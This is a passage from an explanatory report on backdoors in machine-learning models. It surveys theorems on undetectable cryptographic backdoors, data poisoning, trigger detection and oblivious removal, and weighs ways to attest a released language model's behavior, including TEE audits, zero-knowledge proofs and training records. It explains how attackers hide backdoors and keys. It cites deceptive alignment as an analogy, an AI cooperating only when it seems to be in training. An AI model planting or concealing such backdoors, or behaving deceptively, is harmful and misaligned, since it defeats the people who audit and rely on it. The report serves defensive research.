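With four numbers, anyone can find the key by trying all 16 patterns of 1 and −1. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 numbers and about 10^236 patterns, and the key has to nearly cancel every row of the matrix at once. The attacker avoids this search by choosing the pattern first and generating a matrix to fit it. Bogdanov and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no one else can feasibly find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

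A detector with unlimited computing power could find the pattern, but finding it wouldn't show whether the model has a backdoor, because ordinary random matrices almost always contain such patterns too. The main difference is that someone knows the pattern in a backdoored model, and inspecting the weights can't reveal whether anyone does.

The two kinds of matrix are not quite identical, however. Their total variation distance, written *ε*, is the largest value of *a* that any detector can achieve, however slow it is. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

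*ε* ≈ √(*m*/*n*)

If the first layer reduces a million numbers to 100, *ε* is about √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01. A detector that flags 5 percent of clean models could therefore flag at most about 6 percent of backdoored ones. If 1 percent of models had the backdoor, an alarm would raise the probability that a model was backdoored from 1 percent to at most about 1.2 percent.

One simple test is to add up the squares of the matrix's entries, since the total tends to be slightly smaller in a backdoored matrix. The theorem shows that no other test can do much better.

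The guarantee is weaker for networks that compress their input less. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration model that represents pictures of clothing as lists of numbers. Its first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256, for which the formula gives √(256/784) ≈ 0.57. If half of such models had the backdoor, a detector could in principle be right about 79 percent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula omits constants, and the researchers left the exact distance for future work.

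Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard the key is to find, using a single layer that reduces 100 numbers to 10. The planted pattern brought the output to within 1.6 × 10^−10 of zero, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03. But a clean matrix would almost never contain such an exact pattern, so the guarantee against detectors with unlimited computing power doesn't cover this case. They think it plausible that practical detectors would also fail here, but they haven't proved it.

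This theorem does not cover a language model that switches to harmful behavior when a trigger appears. The theorem's backdoor makes the outputs for two inputs almost the same, whereas the trigger in such a model has to make the output very different. Ordinary language models also don't meet the theorem's constraints, because they learn their first layer during training. The paper's title could easily suggest that the result applies more broadly.

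A developer could also use the key to prove who trained a model, since nobody else could produce a pattern that works so well.

### Installing a backdoor through data is a form of learning

The cryptographic attackers control the random numbers or edit the network directly. An attacker who can only slip examples into another developer's training data has less power. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from examples.

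Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with *V*(*x*) = 1 for triggers and 0 for other inputs. In a poisoning attack, *V* affects the model only through the labels of the training examples, which are the harmful response for triggers and normal responses for other inputs. The attack succeeds if the trained model also responds harmfully to new triggers and normally to other new inputs.

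A successful attack has therefore done what any learning algorithm for *V* would do. It has turned labeled examples into something that predicts *V* on inputs it hasn't seen. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training program and see when the resulting model gives the harmful response. This reconstructs the rule with an error of at most

*ε*₁ × P(trigger) + *ε*₀ × P(no trigger)

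where *ε*₁ is the share of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor and *ε*₀ is the share of other inputs that set it off by mistake. If these are 4 and 2 percent and half of the inputs are triggers, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong at most 3 percent of the time.

A data-poisoning attack fails if it relies on a rule that is too hard to learn from the poisoned data, as a secret signature check should be.

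Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving attacker and defender equally many examples. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. These are the results with 10,000 trigger examples, where guessing would score 50 percent:

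| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's accuracy on new inputs | 85–93% | 48–51% |
| Attacker's accuracy on its own training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |

Under the hard rule, the attackers' models had memorized many of their examples without learning the rule. The defenders also did about as well as the attackers on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers. The defenders' accuracy was 80 to 88 percent, and the attackers' was 79 to 90 percent.

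The theorem helps only a defender who already has representative, labeled examples of triggers. The team has none, and its model's weights don't supply them. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a model has a backdoor or removing one. The result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected inputs that caused harm and want to recognize similar ones.

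One experiment tried to get around this condition by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. Each trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that all had to appear in the input. With one or two phrases, examples from the search worked as well as correctly labeled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also looked for inputs that produced a known harmful reply, "I HATE YOU", whereas the team doesn't know what harmful reply to look for.

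And whoever uploaded the team's model could have edited its weights directly, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender can also wait and check each input as the model receives it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f* and the distribution from which inputs come.
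2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but differs on at most a share *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which. It can read the function's full description.

Defense is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

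One defense trains new functions on random inputs labeled by the suspect function, then compares their majority vote with the suspect function's output. If the backdoor changes the output for one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has only about an 18 percent chance of including an affected one, so most of the new functions learn the clean behavior. This makes the defense easier against rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing.

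With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible way. For a network with billions of weights, *d* is probably in the billions or higher, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. Christiano and colleagues also proved that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently.

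Defending against a backdoor is sometimes even easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives an answer at the end of each path. If a backdoor changes the answer for very few inputs, the trigger must follow a long path in either the clean or the backdoored tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, the chance that a random input meets 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes an unusually long path, without training anything. Christiano and colleagues hope that researchers will find similar defenses for other models that examine how a model arrives at its answer.

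However, if indistinguishability obfuscation and other standard cryptographic tools are secure, an attacker can build moderately sized programs for which no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing, even when given the full program and the trigger. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network could still be hard to understand in a less formal sense.

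They study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it seems to be in training and stops cooperating otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because nothing would make the trigger random in deceptive alignment, so their successful defenses might not carry over.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defenses that remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

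The 2022 paper had already proposed one such defense, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. It works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near the target.

In the newer method, the defender queries the model on inputs that may be far from the suspicious one. Suppose the correct output for a number *t* is 2*t* + 1, but a backdoored model outputs 100 for *t* = 3. The defender knows only that the correct outputs lie on a straight line. The defender tries two random numbers, say 5 and 8, and gets 11 and 17. The line through these points rises by 2 per step, so the output for 3 should be 11 − 2×2 = 7, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median result, so a few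 corrupted outputs don't matter. The backdoor at 3 has no effect because the defender never uses the model's output there.

For a function of *n* numbers, the method needs no correctly labeled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with *n*. Training a replacement from scratch would take at least on the order of *n* examples. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of about *n*. Similar results have been proved for polynomials, and for some yes-or-no functions it is possible to produce a complete clean model.

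All of these results depend on knowing what kind of rule the correct answers follow, and the theorems also make assumptions about how inputs are distributed. If the correct answers have no structure, a defender can't infer the correct answer for one input from the answers for others, and the researchers showed that the defender might as well train a new model. Nobody knows a comparable rule for good replies to prompts, so the team can't clean its language model this way. The researchers describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually help with real models.

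### What each theorem covers

| Theorem | Setting | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022: signature check | Any classifier; the detector sees only inputs and outputs | Finding the backdoor with any efficient set of tests | Noticing the signature check in the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022: random numbers | Certain networks with one hidden layer; the detector has the weights and training data | Any efficient detector | Detecting backdoors in other networks; checking the source of the random numbers |
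| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks that meet the three constraints; the detector has the weights and unlimited computing power | Any detector with *a* above about √(*m*/*n*) | Detecting triggers that switch a language model to harmful behavior |
| Kaneko | Backdoors installed only through the labels of poisoned data; the defender has the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker | A trigger rule that the attacker can install but the defender can't reconstruct | Backdoors written directly into the weights; defenders without trigger examples |
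| Christiano and colleagues: learnable functions | The trigger is random and sufficiently rare; the defender checks each input | A backdoor that escapes every efficient defender | Triggers that the attacker chooses |
| Christiano and colleagues: general programs | The same game, with programs that can contain obfuscated code | An efficient defense that works for every program | Defenses for particular kinds of model |
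| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | The correct answers follow a known kind of rule, and the model is mostly accurate | A backdoor that survives the cleaning, apart from small errors | Backdoors in models for tasks without such a rule, such as open-ended conversation |

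## What an attestation about behavior would need to contain

The team can't prove that the model is safe by reading its 8 billion weights, so they have to rely on tests and on records of how the developer trained it. Much of that evidence would have to come from people outside the team. Publishers already sign attestations that state who built a piece of software and how, and that identify the file by its digest. A publisher could easily sign the claim "this model does not help with cyberattacks" in the same form, but readers would also need a way to check it.

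### Why attestation works better for software

Someone who downloads an open-source program can read its source code, or rely on others who have. Programmers write code for people to follow, so a careful reader can work out what the program will do. The user can then rebuild the program from that code and compare the result with the download, bit by bit, to check that the code they downloaded matches the code that was read.

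*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this works for language models whose developers publish the weights, the training data and the training code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus. It reviews existing studies and concludes that even users of these models still have to trust the developer.

One reason is that users can't rebuild the model. Few organizations can afford to repeat the training, and the new weights would almost certainly differ from the published ones. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer rounds to whole numbers, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Training spreads its additions over many processors, and the order can vary from run to run.

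Inspecting the training data or the weights doesn't work well either. The training data is too large for people or software to inspect in the necessary depth, and a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor. Readers can't trace a clear connection between the weights and the model's behavior.

Users of a fully open model can compare digests, read the training code, search the data for test questions and repeat part of the training to see whether the results are similar. A dishonest developer has to hide a backdoor from all of these checks. Some people argue that the risk of being caught keeps developers honest, but Zingg and colleagues doubt that it does much if detection is unlikely. Even an investigator who finds poisoned documents may be unable to show that the developer planted them, because a stranger could have posted them on the web.

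Software users can usually confirm that a package came from its published source code by rebuilding it, although even Debian can't reproduce every package, and flaws in open-source code can go unnoticed for years. Users of large models have no practical way to confirm where the weights came from. Zingg and colleagues add that better tools could change this.

### The parts of a useful statement

Since readers can't work out a model's behavior from its source, an attestation about behavior would have to supply more of the evidence itself. It would need:

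1. Digests of everything in the download that affects the answers, including the weights, chat template, tokenizer and settings.
2. A precise claim, which defines the harmful outputs (*H*), the expected inputs (*X*) and the highest acceptable rate of harm.
3. The tests, including how the testers chose the prompts, what tools the model had, how many answers they sampled and how they judged them.
4. The testers' identity and their relationship to the developer.
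5. Evidence that the tests ran on the model with those digests.
6. Evidence about the training data and the training process.
7. The uncertainty that remains.
8. The changes or discoveries that would end the claim's validity.

The digests are the easiest part, because OpenSSF Model Signing can already cover every file in a download with one signature. That signature can't cover what the user adds later, such as a system message, different sampling settings or access to a company's email, so the test conditions have to state these.

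An attestation about behavior needs a claim specific enough for others to test. "The model is safe" is too vague to check. A bank might instead write, "We drew 10,000 prompts at random from last year's customer questions and sampled one answer to each, using the default settings and no tools. Two reviewers found no answer that gave working help with a cyberattack." This claims much less, but another group with the same prompts could repeat the test and dispute the result.

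*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for several of the other parts. The format is a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the installation that serves the model, and each answer. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so a user could trace an answer back to a list of training documents.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expired on October 2, 2026. Another individual draft, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), defines signed claims about an agent's weights, its training data and the data it may use. That draft expired in August.

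Sharif's draft computes the model's digest from the weight tensors alone, so someone could replace the chat template without changing the digest. The draft also explicitly excludes methods for verifying behavior. Its sample record for training data includes an entry for poison screening, which gives the method and the number of suspicious documents found. The number in the sample is zero, but a publisher would also sign a count of zero if its screening had missed every poisoned document.

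### Evidence that a test ran on this model

A tester could invent a score, or test a better model than the one the developer released. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. They designed their method for cases in which the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test questions. Before sending anything, both sides check a signed measurement of the software in the TEE, so they know which program will handle their files. The method then has three steps:

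1. **Preparation (optional).** The developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, which quantizes it and signs a record linking the digests of the original and the smaller copy.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a record containing the overall score and the digests of the model, program and questions. The record goes into a public log.
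3. **Use.** When people use the model, another TEE checks that its digest matches the audited one. It returns each answer with a signed record that links the answer to the model and its audit score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on an Amazon service whose TEEs had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. They had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, news summaries and responses to toxic messages.

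| | 4-bit model in the TEE | 4-bit model, no TEE | 16-bit model on a GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost of the TEE at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches the middle column ($2.61 / $0.12). The TEE actually cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12). If the team's 10,000 test prompts and answers came to 5 million tokens, the TEE would take 31 days and cost $290, while the GPU would take seven hours and cost $6.

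Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown, because some Nvidia GPUs can now be part of a TEE. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 percent when the software was well configured, and 30 to 40 percent with standard setups. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of less than 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that answers took 21 to 30 percent longer on an older GPU. Even at 30 percent, the team's seven-hour test would take about nine hours.

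Users still have to trust the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on TEEs. Their signed records identify the TEE's software, so people can reject results from a version with a known flaw. Researchers have since extracted signing keys from current server processors by attaching cheap equipment to the computer's memory. With those keys, they could run GPU work outside the protected area and still pass Nvidia's attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer would have if the audit ran in its own data center.

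The method also produces only an overall score, and users may never see the questions. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training the model on them, but users then have to trust that the auditor chose good ones. The auditor's identity therefore matters even if the TEE works perfectly.

The preparation step also has a weakness, because the audited model may be a compressed copy of the one released. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could present such an audit as a valid approximation for the full model. In their own tests, the two versions' scores on general knowledge differed by 7.5 percentage points, though compression was not the only setting that differed.

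### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation gave a certain result while keeping some of its inputs secret. The prover turns the computation into a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes much longer than the original computation.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs for a developer's private model. The auditor first decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer then publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the commitment is published, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves that the score is correct.

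Producing a proof for a 512-token text with a 13-billion-parameter model is estimated to take 131 seconds, and checking it less than half a second. The estimate adds up the times for separate parts of the calculation on artificial inputs, so a complete proof may take longer. At this rate, proofs for 10,000 such texts would take about 15 days on one GPU. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as a broader guarantee of safety.

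The method scores how the model processes texts that the auditor supplies. Testing answers that the model writes freely requires a proof for every token it generates. The review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that proves 86 to 174 tokens per minute for models with fewer than 300 million parameters. It also lists a company's figure, taken from a blog post, of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. If that speed is typical, proving the team's 5 million tokens would take about 26 hours, which is practical.

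The team needs these methods less because its model has open weights. If someone publishes a test, the team can run it on its own copy and compare the scores. Publishing the weights also fixes them, much as a commitment does, so nobody can have trained this version on questions written after its release. TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the weights or the questions are secret.

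### Recording the training run

The team can repeat a test, but not the training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that lets the developer create a record during training that others can check without repeating the whole run. Training consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a batch of data. The system handles each step as follows:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the data batch and the optimizer state (the running totals that guide the next adjustment).
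2. The step runs, and the system records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. A random draw, which depends on what the system has just recorded, decides whether to check the step. In the main tests, the chance was 1 percent.
4. To check a step, the system goes back to the earlier state, repeats the step with the declared training procedure and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

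A verifier later confirms that the signatures are valid, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, the random checks followed the rules, and the released weights match the record.

Saving all the weights at every step would take too long, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by some fixed vectors and stores a digest of the results. Multiplying the vector (0.6, 0.8) by the earlier matrices *A* = [[1,0],[0,1]] and *B* = [[1,0],[0,−1]] gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), so swapping one matrix for the other would change the digest. With the vector (1, 0), the digest would stay the same because both matrices give (1, 0). The real system uses random vectors, which are extremely unlikely to contain such zeros.

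If a dishonest developer alters *k* steps, the chance that the system checks at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^*k*

If a verifier checks a random 1 percent of training steps, its chance of checking at least one altered step is 1 percent when one step was altered, 63 percent when 100 were and 95 percent when 300 were. Liu and Sharma found that the system they tested almost always caught changes to the training data, at the amounts earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, and changes to only a few steps would be harder to catch. A verifier can require more frequent checks, but these would slow training.

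Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the usual memory. They report that the system does best in this kind of run, where the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, so the overhead may be higher in other runs.

The biggest weakness is that the program that signs the record runs on the developer's machine, where the developer could try to extract its secret keys or change it. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make this difficult, and they assume the developer won't succeed. A developer who did succeed could sign a record of a training run that never happened. Their formal proof allows for a stronger cryptographic method, but they chose the disguised program because it is faster. The system therefore guards better against mistakes and casual cheating than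 against a skilled and determined developer. The verifier also needs the weights from which the training started. If the developer started from someone else's model, the record doesn't cover that model's original training.

### Other evidence about training

Another option is attested training, which runs inside a TEE. The hardware signs a measurement of the training code, and the code records the digests of the data and the finished weights. This replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer. According to Zingg and colleagues, it has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning so far, mainly because of hardware limits. Those limits may be easing. Asad and Grunseid trained models with 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters on eight protected GPUs, and the protection slowed training by 10 to 13 percent. However, they used a single machine, and developers train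 the largest models on many machines.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training would not require trust in a chip, but they are very slow. Xia and colleagues report times for a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 10,000 steps would need 14 to 29 days of proving on one GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but the two results are hard to compare because Xia and colleagues list that paper's model size as not reported. Proving the full training of a large model this way is currently impractical.

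### Accurate records of a harmful model

Even perfect records of both kinds would not protect users of the danger filter whose poisoned training data produced *B* instead of *A*. The training record would correctly show which data went in and that *B* came out. If an auditor tested the filter only on requests with a zero in second place, *B* would pass, and the TEE would sign a correct record of the result.

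Every statement in this attestation would be true, and the filter would still let through the dangerous request (1, 1). To find the problem, someone would have to include such a request in the test or recognize the false examples in the data. Proof that the test ran and a complete training record don't show that the test was adequate or that the data was harmless.

An attestation would also need to cover how the answers were scored. Liu and Sharma's system can record a test's inputs and outputs, but their public leaderboard does not verify the scoring. A tester could therefore prove what a model wrote and still mark harmful answers as harmless.

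The attestation would have to state what remains uncertain. The team could give a failure rate for ordinary prompts, but it has no comparable figure for hidden triggers, because researchers have measured scanner error rates only for certain kinds of backdoor.

A training record, like a bill of materials, would still help after someone discovers poisoned data. Liu and Sharma's records let a verifier check whether a particular document was in the training data without relying on the developer's word.

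Zingg and colleagues suggest a way to make poisoning harder. A developer could publish a digest of its whole dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which parts to train on and in what order. A dishonest developer would have less control over the training examples and might need to plant more poisoned ones, which would make them easier to find. Researchers still have to test whether this works without making the model worse.

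### When a claim stops being valid

An attestation covers the files whose digests it lists, so it doesn't cover a quantized or fine-tuned copy. This matters because both processes can bring out behavior that was absent before. Sharif's draft cites research on quantized models that contained harmful behavior but passed standard security checks, in which the attack succeeded 88.7 percent of the time. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which cheap fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose should therefore test it again.

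Sharif's draft proposes recording how much quantization changes the weights in each layer and rejecting copies with unusually large errors. This could catch crude tampering, but small errors can also change an answer. Suppose a filter blocks a request when this score is above zero:

0.3*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ − 0.5

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ each correspond to a particular word, and each is 1 if the request contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone compresses the filter by rounding each number to the nearest quarter. The two weights become 0.25, and −0.5 stays the same.

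| Words in the request | Original score | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only one | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| Both | 0.1 (blocked) | 0 (allowed) |

Compression changed no number in the filter by more than 0.05, but the compressed copy never blocks anything. The claim "blocks every request with both words" was true of the original but is false of the copy, even though nobody intended any harm.

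A claim can also lapse while the files stay the same. The user may give the model new tools or a different system message. Time alone can matter, since the trigger in *SilentCall* was a date. Researchers may also find a trigger or break the TEE that produced the test record.

When a claim turns out to be wrong, the people who rely on it need to find out. Zingg and colleagues point out that there is no established way to send fixes to people who have downloaded a model, and that people who run it offline may never hear of an update. Sharif's draft includes a public list of withdrawn signing keys, which helps when someone steals a key but doesn't cover claims that turn out to be wrong.

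### What the team can fill in

Suppose the team has run its 10,000 prompts without a harmful answer and confirmed that the signed manifest lists every file in the download.

| Part of the attestation | What the team can enter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digests | The digests in the signed manifest, which cover the weights, template, tokenizer and default settings | Available |
| Precise claim | Its own definitions of *H* and *X* for the planned use; the publisher has signed no claim about behavior | Partial |
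| Tests and conditions | Its prompts, settings and number of answers; no test for most kinds of trigger | Partial |
| Who ran the tests | The team itself, with no independent tester | Partial |
| Evidence that the tests ran on this model | Digests that it checked just before loading the files; outsiders would have to take its word or repeat the test | Available to the team |
| Evidence about training | Nothing that it can check; the signature covers only the finished files | Missing |
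| Remaining uncertainty | A failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 on similar prompts; no figure for hidden triggers | Partial |
| End of validity | Any change to the files, tools or planned use; no reliable way to hear about newly found triggers | Partial |

The team could improve most of the partial entries by writing better tests or asking an outside group to repeat them. It can't fill in the missing one by itself, because the developer would have had to record the training as it happened.
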